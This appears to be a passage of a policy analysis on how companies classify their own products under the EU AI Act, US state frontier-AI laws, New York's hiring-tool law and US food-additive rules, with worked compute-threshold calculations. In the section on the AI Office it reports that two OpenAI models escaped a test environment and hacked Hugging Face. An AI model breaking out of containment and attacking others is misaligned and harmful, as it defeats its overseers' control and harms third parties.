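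Suppose the authority sends that second notification on 1 June 2028. Other authorities and the Commission then have until 1 September to object. If nobody does, the Act treats the national measure as justified, and authorities in the other member states must also act against the tool without undue delay. If somebody objects, the Commission consults the authority and the vendor and has until 1 December to decide. If it upholds the measure, every member state must restrict the tool; otherwise, the first country must lift its measure.

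A token issuer that lost in one US trial court could still hope for a different answer from another judge. The CV vendor would have much less chance of a second answer, since one unopposed national decision can close the whole EU market to it. The opposite risk is that authorities with few staff will not look closely at each other's decisions during the three months they have to object.

If the AI Office is responsible for the tool instead of a national authority, a separate procedure applies. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish its decisions, with the names of the parties and any penalties. This includes decisions to close a case because there are no grounds to establish non-compliance. Other vendors could learn from those decisions, which they could not do when the SEC dropped an investigation without comment. Article 80 does not require national authorities to publish their decisions.

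### The same tool without the score

In another version of this example, the tool still reads every CV but no longer scores or ranks anyone. It copies each applicant's employers, dates, qualifications and languages into a table, in the order the applications arrived. The recruiter searches for a term such as "forklift certificate" and sees every applicant whose CV mentions one.

The tool is still meant for recruitment, so the vendor still has to document its reasons and register, but the tool now has a good claim to the exemption. The Act's examples of narrow procedural tasks include turning unstructured text into structured data, and its examples of preparatory tasks include indexing and searching. The tool does not evaluate anybody, so it does not profile. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) gives a very similar example of an exempt system,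 one that organises the information in CVs to make recruiters' searches easier.

The recruiter could still use the table to make bad or discriminatory decisions, but she chooses the search terms, and the tool adds no assessment.

The vendor could lose the exemption through a small update. If it adds a button that sorts the results "by relevance", the tool is ranking applicants again. A search box that accepts a request like "people who would fit in a small team" has the same effect, because the software must assess each applicant to answer it. If the vendor sells a separate scoring module that works from the table, the Commission would assess the two together. An employer that adapts the table tool to score applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and take on the provider's duties.

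### Objections to the draft guidelines

The guidelines arrived late. The datalawgy blog's *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that the Act required them by 2 February 2026, but adds that the postponement of the high-risk rules may make up for the delay. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that the Commission produced the guidance industry had been asking for in the same week that the deadlines moved. The consultation was first due to close on 23 June, and the Commission later gave 23 July as the date. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) still treated the text as a draft after the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, so the adopted wording may differ.

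The treatment of general assistants is more contentious. Organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because people can use them for any purpose (DLA Piper, 2026). Under the draft they are not, but if a provider markets a system broadly and does not exclude high-risk uses, the Commission counts those uses as part of the system's intended purpose.

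A provider could object that the Act defines intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" separately, and that the Commission is merging them. The Commission can reply that a company that advertises its assistant for every kind of office work has described a purpose that includes screening job applicants. That reply is good when the advertising is that broad, but weaker when the provider has never mentioned recruitment, since silence is not much evidence of intention. Either way, a provider can protect itself by stating its exclusions clearly and keeping its marketing consistent with them.

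Employers and vendors may also feel that the narrow reading leaves little of the exemption for recruitment software. Most of what a recruiter would pay for, such as shortlists and fit scores, involves evaluating people, so the exempt tools are mostly clerical. This is largely because of the profiling rule, which the legislators wrote. The Commission can add a new condition to the list if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk, but it cannot change the profiling rule. A vendor that wants an exemption for accurate and well-tested CV ranking will have to persuade Parliament and the Council to change the Act.

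The narrow reading is also easier to apply, because an authority can decide most cases from what the software produces, without measuring how much each recruiter relied on it. A looser test would favour vendors whose customers claim to read every CV.

### Customers who doubt the declaration

An employer that uses a high-risk system has its own duties, and breaching them carries the same maximum fine as breaching a provider's duties. If the provider's exemption is valid, the employer has none of these duties. If an authority later rejects the exemption, the employer may have been using a high-risk system without the safeguards the Act requires. The Commission encourages buyers to check the database before they buy.

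Employers will not learn much from the shortened entry. A careful employer would ask the vendor for the full assessment, which the vendor does not have to show to customers, and might want a contract that makes the vendor pay if the declaration turns out to be wrong. It might also buy from a competitor that accepts high-risk status. The vendor could then lose sales long before an authority looks into the declaration, much as Coinbase suspended trading in XRP before any judge had considered its status.

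Some buyers will prefer not to question a provider's claim that its system is exempt, because the exemption saves them work too. Under Article 86, people can demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them if the decision relied on a high-risk system. An employer that accepts a provider's claim that a CV-ranking tool is exempt can tell a rejected applicant that this right does not apply.

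## How a model acquires systemic-risk status, and how a provider can contest it

Unlike the CV vendor, which had to judge whether its software evaluated people, a company that trains a general-purpose AI model mostly has to add up the computation used in training. If the total exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, even if no official has examined it. But the company does the calculation itself, and near the threshold the result depends on figures that nobody outside the company has.

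### The presumption and the two-week notice

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model acquires systemic-risk status automatically if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission can designate any other model only if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

Benchmarks and other indicators are supposed to show which models have high-impact capabilities, but the European Commission had not chosen any when it approved its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* in July 2025. Until it does, it accepts only two triggers for a notice, which are passing 10^25 FLOP and making a large enough change to a model that already has systemic-risk status.

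Suppose a company trains a model with 6×10^24 operations and finds that it performs as well as the best models. On a literal reading of Article 51, the model has systemic-risk status, and Article 52 requires the company to notify the Commission. On the Commission's reading, the company has nothing to notify, so it can treat the model as ordinary until the Commission designates it. This is the closest parallel in this part of the Act to a token issuer concluding, without announcing it, that its token was not a security.

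According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the day its model passes the threshold or the day it becomes known that it will. Companies plan large training runs and reserve chips well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run starts. A developer planning to use 3×10^25 floating-point operations may therefore have to give notice before it has a trained model. The notice contains the estimate, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider arrived at it.

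A developer that expects to stay below the 10^25 threshold has to keep tracking its model's training compute after release, because the Commission treats any later training by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider whose model passes the threshold only through an update after release could argue that the update does not count, since the Act's preamble describes the total as including work meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". The Commission could answer that this description does not exclude later work.

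### What the Commission counts

The guidelines' general rule is that providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission does not try to list every case, since training methods change quickly, but it gives examples of computation that counts and computation that does not.

| Counts toward the total | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming |
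| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the company throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the company merges into the model or starts from | Training a larger "parent" model that the new model learns from |

If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to produce all 100. It can leave out failed experiments and the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during later training. The Commission counts every operation equally, including low-precision ones.

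The exclusion of parent models is the one most likely to cause trouble. In distillation, a company trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. It could train a parent with 8×10^25 operations, keep it in-house, and release a student trained with 5×10^24. The company would count the compute used to generate private training data with the parent, but not the much larger amount used to train the parent. The student could fall below the threshold while inheriting much of the parent's ability. If the Commission thought the student's risks were systemic, it would have to designate the model.

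### One training run, two answers

Providers can estimate the total from the hardware or from the model's design. The hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the average utilisation, meaning the share of that peak the chips achieve.

Suppose a developer runs 4,000 chips for 90 days. Each has a peak speed of 9.9×10^14 operations a second, about the figure the European Commission uses for Nvidia's H100. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the chips could perform at most 3.08×10^25 operations. Whether the training run exceeds the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations depends on how much of that capacity it uses.

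| Average utilisation | Estimated total | Range with a 30% error | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.92×10^25 | 0.65–1.20×10^25 | No |
| 35% | 1.08×10^25 | 0.75–1.40×10^25 | Yes |
| 50% | 1.54×10^25 | 1.08–2.00×10^25 | Yes |

The estimate crosses the threshold at a utilisation of about 32.5%. The Commission assumed 50% in its worked examples, which would put this run well above the threshold. The term "utilisation" is also ambiguous. Common monitoring software uses it for the share of time a chip is busy, which can be above 90% while the chip performs far fewer operations than it could at its peak. A developer that put that number into the formula would report nearly three times the compute it had used.

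The range in the third column reflects the Commission's tolerance for error. A provider can use any method that, in its best judgement, gives an estimate accurate to within 30%, and it should document its assumptions and the uncertainty. A developer that honestly reports 0.92×10^25 may therefore have used 1.2×10^25. The Commission does not explain what should happen when the range straddles the threshold, but it tells providers to compare the estimate itself with 10^25, so this developer does not have to notify. It would have to if the run went on for another eight days.

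The other method uses the model's design. For standard dense large language models, the total is roughly 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter per token for the model to process the text and four more for it to learn from its errors. A model with 70 billion parameters and 22 trillion training tokens comes to 0.92×10^25 operations.

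The two methods can give different figures for the same run. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them, and the Commission lets them leave this repeated work out of the count. The chips still perform it, so it raises the hardware figure but not the design figure. Our developer could calculate 1.08×10^25 from its chips and 0.92×10^25 from its model's design, and have a defensible reason to report the lower figure. A developer that chose the lower figure without such a reason would be in a weaker position, because the Commission asks developers for their best judgement.

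### Companies that modify someone else's model

The Commission did not want every company that modifies another company's model to become a provider, so it set a rough test. A company becomes the provider of the new version if its modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original carried systemic risk, the new version is presumed to have high-impact capabilities too, and the new provider has to notify the Commission.

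Outsiders often do not know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP when the original carries systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 FLOP when it does not.

A company can also push a model above the threshold by modifying it. Suppose the original was trained with 0.8×10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. A second company adds 0.3×10^25 operations of training, more than a third of the original amount, so it becomes a provider. Because it started from the existing weights, it apparently has to count the compute used to train them as well. That brings the total to 1.1×10^25, so the second company would have to submit a notice, although the first never did.

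The European Commission justifies a relative test on the grounds that a bigger model needs more compute to learn the same amount of new data. The test is a reasonable measure of effort but measures danger poorly, because a company can strip out a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The one-third figure is only "indicative", and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a regulator could pursue a small but dangerous modification. The modifier would reply that it had relied on the published number. The Commission expects few modifications to reach that number for now.

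### Arguing against the status

Under Article 52, a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations can submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notice that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The arguments fail if the provider cannot demonstrate this.

The European Commission adds three conditions in its guidelines. The provider must produce the evidence. If it disputes the presumption of high-impact capabilities, its arguments must be "manifestly calling into question this presumption", a demanding phrase that does not appear in Article 52. It also cannot rely on safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests is still a model with systemic risk, even if the provider is managing that risk well.

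The most promising argument is that the model is not among the best. The Commission says that the standard for "high-impact" rises as the leading models improve. It compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice, and considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A developer that used 1.08×10^25 operations in late 2026 and trails the leaders on most benchmarks has a much better case than one that used the same amount in 2023. The developer should submit its benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's size, data, training techniques and expected use of tools.

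It is harder to see how a provider could admit that its model is among the best and still show that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission leaves the possibility open but gives no example of an argument that would work.

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends the provider a draft decision and lets the provider see the file and respond. The final decision includes reasons. Most token issuers got less from the SEC, which left much of its reasoning unstated when it settled cases or dropped investigations. But neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the Commission to decide.

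A provider must comply with the duties for models with systemic risk while its challenge is pending. Under the guidelines, presenting arguments "does not suspend" these duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. A provider that wins after five months will therefore have spent that time evaluating the model and reporting incidents under rules that the Commission ultimately decided it did not need to follow.

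A provider that contests the status successfully still has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if its information turns out to have been seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later on other grounds.

Together, these rules give a developer close to the threshold little reason to contest systemic-risk status. To do so, it would have to hand over a detailed technical file, carry the burden of proof and comply in the meantime. It could avoid all of that by estimating utilisation at 30% instead of 35%, so disputes are more likely to be about the compute calculation than about whether the model poses systemic risk.

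### Designation below the threshold

If a provider fails to notify the Commission that its model meets the automatic condition, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider, and the duties date back to when the model met the condition. The Commission can also designate a model that never met the condition, such as the distilled student. The duties then begin when the Commission informs the provider.

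For this second kind of designation it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
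- the number of registered end users

The Act does not set weights for the criteria, and the Commission can amend the annex. The Commission says in its FAQ that autonomy and tool use can be decisive, so a model built to operate a computer on its own is more likely to be designated than its compute suggests. Reach is easier to measure than autonomy, but the threshold of 10,000 business users is low for a model sold through a large cloud service. Designating models mainly by reach would catch popular models more than dangerous ones.

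The scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a designation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. It can do so when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the status. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and identify a contact at the provider. The Commission decides whether to act on it. Article 52 mentions only alerts about a concrete risk as a ground for designation, but this should rarely matter because the Commission can also designate on its own initiative.

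A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation based on Annex XIII once six months have passed since the decision. The request has to contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again. A provider that thinks the designation was wrong from the start has no new reasons to offer and would have to go to the EU courts instead.

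A model's age might be the best new reason to request reassessment. One that matched the leading models in 2026 may be far behind them by 2028, and the Commission's definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the leading models improve. But the reassessment procedure covers only designated models. Article 52 has no equivalent for a provider that passed 10^25 floating-point operations and notified the Commission, since that provider had its chance to argue when it notified. Read literally, the article could make it harder for that provider to lose the status than for one whose model the Commission had to designate.

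### No published list

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission has been able to accept or reject providers' arguments and designate models since 2 August 2025. There is no official confirmation that it has designated any model, and its web page on Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list.

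The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). That category concerns the service people use, so the designation does not settle the status of the models behind it.

Models could have the status even if the list were empty, because most acquire it without a decision. Mätzler, who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that when the AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, it asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions. The AI Office therefore has its own view of which providers have such models.

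A public list of models with systemic-risk status would also help companies that modify existing models. A company that does not know the original model's training compute must know whether that model has the status to apply the one-third rule properly, because the two fallback figures differ by a factor of 100. Researchers could also use the list to ask why a model with a large reported budget was missing. Without a list, outsiders cannot tell a provider that wrongly puts itself below the threshold from one that is correctly below it.

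### Whether 10^25 is still the right number

EU legislators set the threshold at 10^25 in 2023, when very few models exceeded it. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above it, and the total must be higher now. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the number, but it had not committed to doing so.

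The definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the threshold, because it refers to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a threshold that dozens of models pass no longer identifies those. Each model that passes also adds a notice and a file to the workload of an office with limited staff. Smaller developers that only recently reached this scale have to take on duties written for the leading developers, or argue that the duties should not apply to them.

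One argument against raising the threshold is that the models it would newly exclude could still be dangerous. A model trained with 10^25 operations today is probably more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023, because developers have learned to get more out of each operation. A level of skill that was worrying three years ago, for example at finding security flaws, does not become harmless because other models have overtaken it. Companies have also planned around the threshold, and changing it often would make it less useful for planning.

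The Commission's duty to update the threshold does not resolve this, because the two developments that Article 51 gives as examples are reasons to change it in opposite directions. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware lets more companies afford 10^25 floating-point operations, which is a reason to raise it.

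The Commission would make the change through a delegated act, which takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, or six if they extend the period. In preparation, its research service coordinated a pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025, and one of their six reports was about compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025). The Commission could also add benchmarks to the compute test, which would deal with the distillation gap better than any single number. Companies would then argue about test results as well as compute, and they can influence both.

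Raising the threshold would only move the problem in the worked example to developers with ten times as many chips. Those developers can more easily afford to comply, and their models are clearly not ordinary ones. This modestly supports a higher threshold, combined with more use of designation below it. But there is no confirmed designation so far, so it is unclear whether the Commission can use that power quickly.

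### What the AI Office can check

The AI Office could check a compute estimate by using its power to demand documents. A provider's technical documentation must cover the computing resources and energy used in training, so an official could compare the reported utilisation with the electricity consumption or the cloud bill.

Under the open-source exemption, a developer that releases its model freely and estimates its training compute at 0.92×10^25 floating-point operations does not have to keep the documentation that would best show whether that estimate is right. The European Commission expects the developer to document its assumptions about compute, but the Commission's guidelines are not binding. The AI Office can still send the developer a formal request for information.

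Few staff do this work. In the last week of July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in the unit that uses the new powers. Three days later, McNeil (2026), writing for the Associated Press, described a new team of 38. Either figure is roughly one person for each model that Epoch AI had found above the threshold a year earlier. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the non-profit Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

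The Commission sent the first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers began, under the title "Simple request for information". The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described them to Euractiv. Its article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission did not write to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some.

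The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and after that it can impose a fine.

None of these publicly known questions was about whether a company had classified its model correctly. The AI Office did open channels through which it might find out, including tools for complaints and whistleblowers. According to Mätzler, it expects that providers have already checked the criteria themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that The Future Society, Pour Demain and others sent to EU leaders in November. The signatories objected that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about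 compute and test results.

The AI Office has been focused on other matters. In July two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship Sol, broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

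These incidents raise the question, posed in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The compute threshold cannot answer this. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission, however, treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the main training run and expects a notice at about that time.

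A provider could argue that an unreleased model trained with 5×10^25 operations is not yet a general-purpose AI model, and so cannot legally carry systemic risk. The European Commission's best reply is that some unreleased models legally count as being on the market. Its guidelines include models that a company uses internally for processes essential to a product or service it sells. An unreleased model that writes and checks the code of its developer's paid service could qualify. If the developer has only tested the model, the developer has the stronger argument. Sol is an easier case because OpenAI had already released it.

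### The test in three US states

US developers also have to work out their own status under state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

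Our developer with 4,000 chips would need about 37,000 of the same chips, running for the same 90 days at 35% utilisation, to reach the 10^26 threshold. The same model can therefore have systemic-risk status in the EU and fall below California's threshold.

A developer in California has less to argue about than one in Europe. It cannot avoid the status by showing that its model is weak or harmless, because the 10^26 threshold is part of the definition, not a rebuttable presumption. No state agency can designate a model below the threshold, however capable it is. The status applies once a company starts training, so the developer cannot argue that its model was still in development. It can contest only the compute estimate and the revenue figure. Revenue is easier to check because large companies have audited accounts, though a company may dispute which affiliates belong in the total.

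New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it uses the same two figures but adds a register. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large frontier developers, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. If a company with billions in revenue and a well-known model is missing from the register, a journalist or competitor can ask why. The EU list would let outsiders make the same check for individual models if the Commission published it.

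Illinois has gone furthest on verification. Its SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028. An auditor could test the compute records that EU officials have so far had to take largely on trust. But the duty to hire an auditor falls only on a company that accepts it is a large frontier developer, so a company that has misjudged its status, or prefers not to examine it closely, will have no auditor to correct it.

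## How often companies misclassify themselves, and who finds out

There is no reliable estimate of how often companies misclassify their own products under any of the laws discussed so far. Calculating one would require a list of the products, each company's classification of its own product, and the correct classification, and nobody has compiled all three. Researchers and auditors have measured parts of the problem, mostly for AI systems, hiring software, food ingredients and tokens.

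Their results mix several kinds of behaviour. A company may be unsure which category applies. It may suspect that the strict category applies but declare the lighter one, which is strategic under-declaration. Or it may publish nothing and answer no questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has checked its status.

| Subject | Who looked | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems under the draft AI Act, 2023 | Research organisation | 106 systems | 40% unclear |
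| AI startups under the final Act, 2026 | Research organisation | 628 German startups | 11% unclear |
| Hiring software in New York, 2023 | University researchers | 391 employers | 18 had posted a bias audit |
| New York City's enforcement, 2023–2025 | State auditors | 32 companies with posted audits | City found 1 problem, auditors at least 17 |
| Food ingredients, 2014 | Advocacy group | Suppliers' public material | 275 chemicals apparently sold without notice to the regulator |
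| Token sales, 2017 | Academics | 50 largest sales | Code often lacked protections for buyers |

### AI systems that specialists could not classify

Even people with no product to sell can be unsure how to classify an AI system. In March 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) applied the competing drafts to 106 systems that companies use in their everyday operations. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and left the other 40% unclear, so anywhere from 18% to 58% of the systems could have been high-risk. Many of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment or law enforcement.

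Some of this uncertainty came from the system descriptions rather than the law. appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, which grew out of the 2023 work, lists missing details as one cause of unclear results. It also warns that the systems are mostly industrial and mostly from Germany and the rest of the EU, and that the reviewers did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption, which was not yet in the Act.

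In 2026, appliedAI Institute's larger study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, collected 2,451 uses of AI from the websites and product material of 628 German startups. A language model classified the uses under the final Act, and lawyers reviewed the results. The study gave each startup the status of its riskiest use. It could not classify 69 startups (11%), and it classified 142 of the other 559 (25.4%) as high-risk.

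The fall from 40% to 11% does not show that the law has become clearer, because the samples and methods were different. The remaining doubts often concerned facts that the startup knew and the reviewers did not. Software that monitors batteries might be high-risk if it performs a safety function. A shift-planning tool might be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers but high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. An official who reads only a provider's short entry in the EU database will have the same difficulty.

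The researchers concluded that the European Commission's 2021 estimate, that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, does not fit German startups. But they compared a share of companies with the Commission's share of applications, and the startups averaged almost four uses each. If 7% of uses were high-risk and randomly distributed, about a quarter of startups with four uses would have at least one high-risk use (1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 25%). A startup's products usually resemble each other, so the real share of high-risk uses is probably higher than 7%, but it could still be within the Commission's range.

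Neither study compared the reviewers' answers with the companies' own, so the results indicate roughly how many providers will find it hard to classify their systems, but not how many will misclassify them.

### Employers that posted nothing

New York City has faced the hiring-tool problem in practice since July 2023, when Local Law 144 took effect. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

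The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply to it because its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several, so two employers using identical software can have different statuses. The Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act leave less room for this, because classification under them depends mainly on what the software produces.

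For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites and job listings for the required documents, as an applicant would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer in October and November 2023. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates.

The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that complied with the law as the researchers interpreted it.

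Wright and colleagues did not claim from these numbers that the other employers had broken the law. They listed seven possible reasons for finding nothing, including that the employer did not use such a tool, had not heard of the law, had decided that its tool was not covered, was still looking for an auditor, or had sent its notices by email. They used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

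Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, then emailed employers on the researchers' behalf. Only 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, but others may have read the definition in their own favour. The researchers could not check, because they could not see how recruiters used the scores. Another employer said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply with the law. One employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered.

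Most employers in the sample offered professional jobs. The students did not apply for the jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The study was also done in the law's first five months, and more employers may have posted audits since.

### Audits that employers kept to themselves

There is stronger evidence that some employers knew they were covered and withheld their audit results. In interviews for a companion study, people who worked in the audit industry said clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them. The interviewees also thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of a common rule of thumb in US discrimination law, which says a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group.

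The published audits looked much better, with only nine of their 386 ratios below 80%. Employers with good results may have been more willing to publish, although Wright and colleagues could not rule out measurement errors. They also found an archived copy of an audit that an employer had taken down before the study began. It had two ratios below 80%, and the employer did not answer their questions about it.

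An employer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that breaking Local Law 144's disclosure rules was a smaller financial risk than complying. The law allows fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a bad audit would be useful evidence for the plaintiffs.

### What the city missed

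The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

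The difference concerns companies that had already accepted that the law covered them. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, and that the problems involved matters such as data, methods and the auditor's independence. The comparison shows that the department did a poor job of checking documents it already had. It cannot show how many employers had wrongly decided that the law did not cover them, and those employers would be harder to find.

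Applicants were unlikely to report those employers either. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department received very few complaints and did not consistently ask the city's technology office to help decide whether a tool was covered.

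The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it would not study why complaints were so rare or set up a process for finding violations without them. Because the department does not look for violations itself, their absence from its files is weak evidence that companies comply.

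This may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities.

### Food ingredients that companies declare safe

US food law has relied on self-declared status for much longer. A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it adds a new substance to food, unless qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe (GRAS) for its intended use. According to PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026), companies have been able to reach that conclusion themselves for nearly 70 years and start selling without telling the FDA.

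In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA generally had no information about ingredients whose makers had not notified it. Neltner and Maffini (2014), in *Generally Recognized as Secret*, a report for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, searched public material for such ingredients. They identified 275 chemicals that 56 companies appeared to be selling on the basis of undisclosed safety findings. The count is a minimum because they could find only chemicals that someone had advertised.

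They also reported that about one in five of the notices companies did send ended in rejection or withdrawal. This is the closest figure to an error rate in the evidence, but it is rough. It could be too high, because companies sometimes withdraw a notice to gather more data, and a withdrawal does not prove that an ingredient is dangerous. It could also be too low, because companies that volunteer for review are probably more careful than those that do not.

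The people who made the safety findings were rarely independent. *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe* (Neltner, Alger, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2013) examined 451 voluntary notices. Employees of the manufacturer made 22.4% of the assessments, employees of a consulting firm it had chosen made 13.3%, and expert panels selected by the manufacturer or its consultants made the rest. The conclusions may still have been correct, but the assessors had little reason to reach one the manufacturer didn't want.

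Sometimes customers are the first to learn of a mistake. In 2022 hundreds of people fell ill after eating a frozen lentil dish that contained flour from the seeds of the tara tree. The company recalled the product long before the FDA concluded in 2024 that tara flour did not meet the "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) standard.

On 11 August 2026 the FDA proposed making GRAS notification mandatory. Morrison Foerster's *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification* (2026) gives 9 December as the deadline for comments and stresses that the rule would not create an approval system. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) says a company could start selling a substance before notifying the FDA and continue during the review. The firm expects opponents to challenge the rule in court. Covington (2026) describes a shorter notice for substances already on the market, and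 Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) says companies would have a year to use it. The FDA would count a failure to notify as one reason to review a substance.

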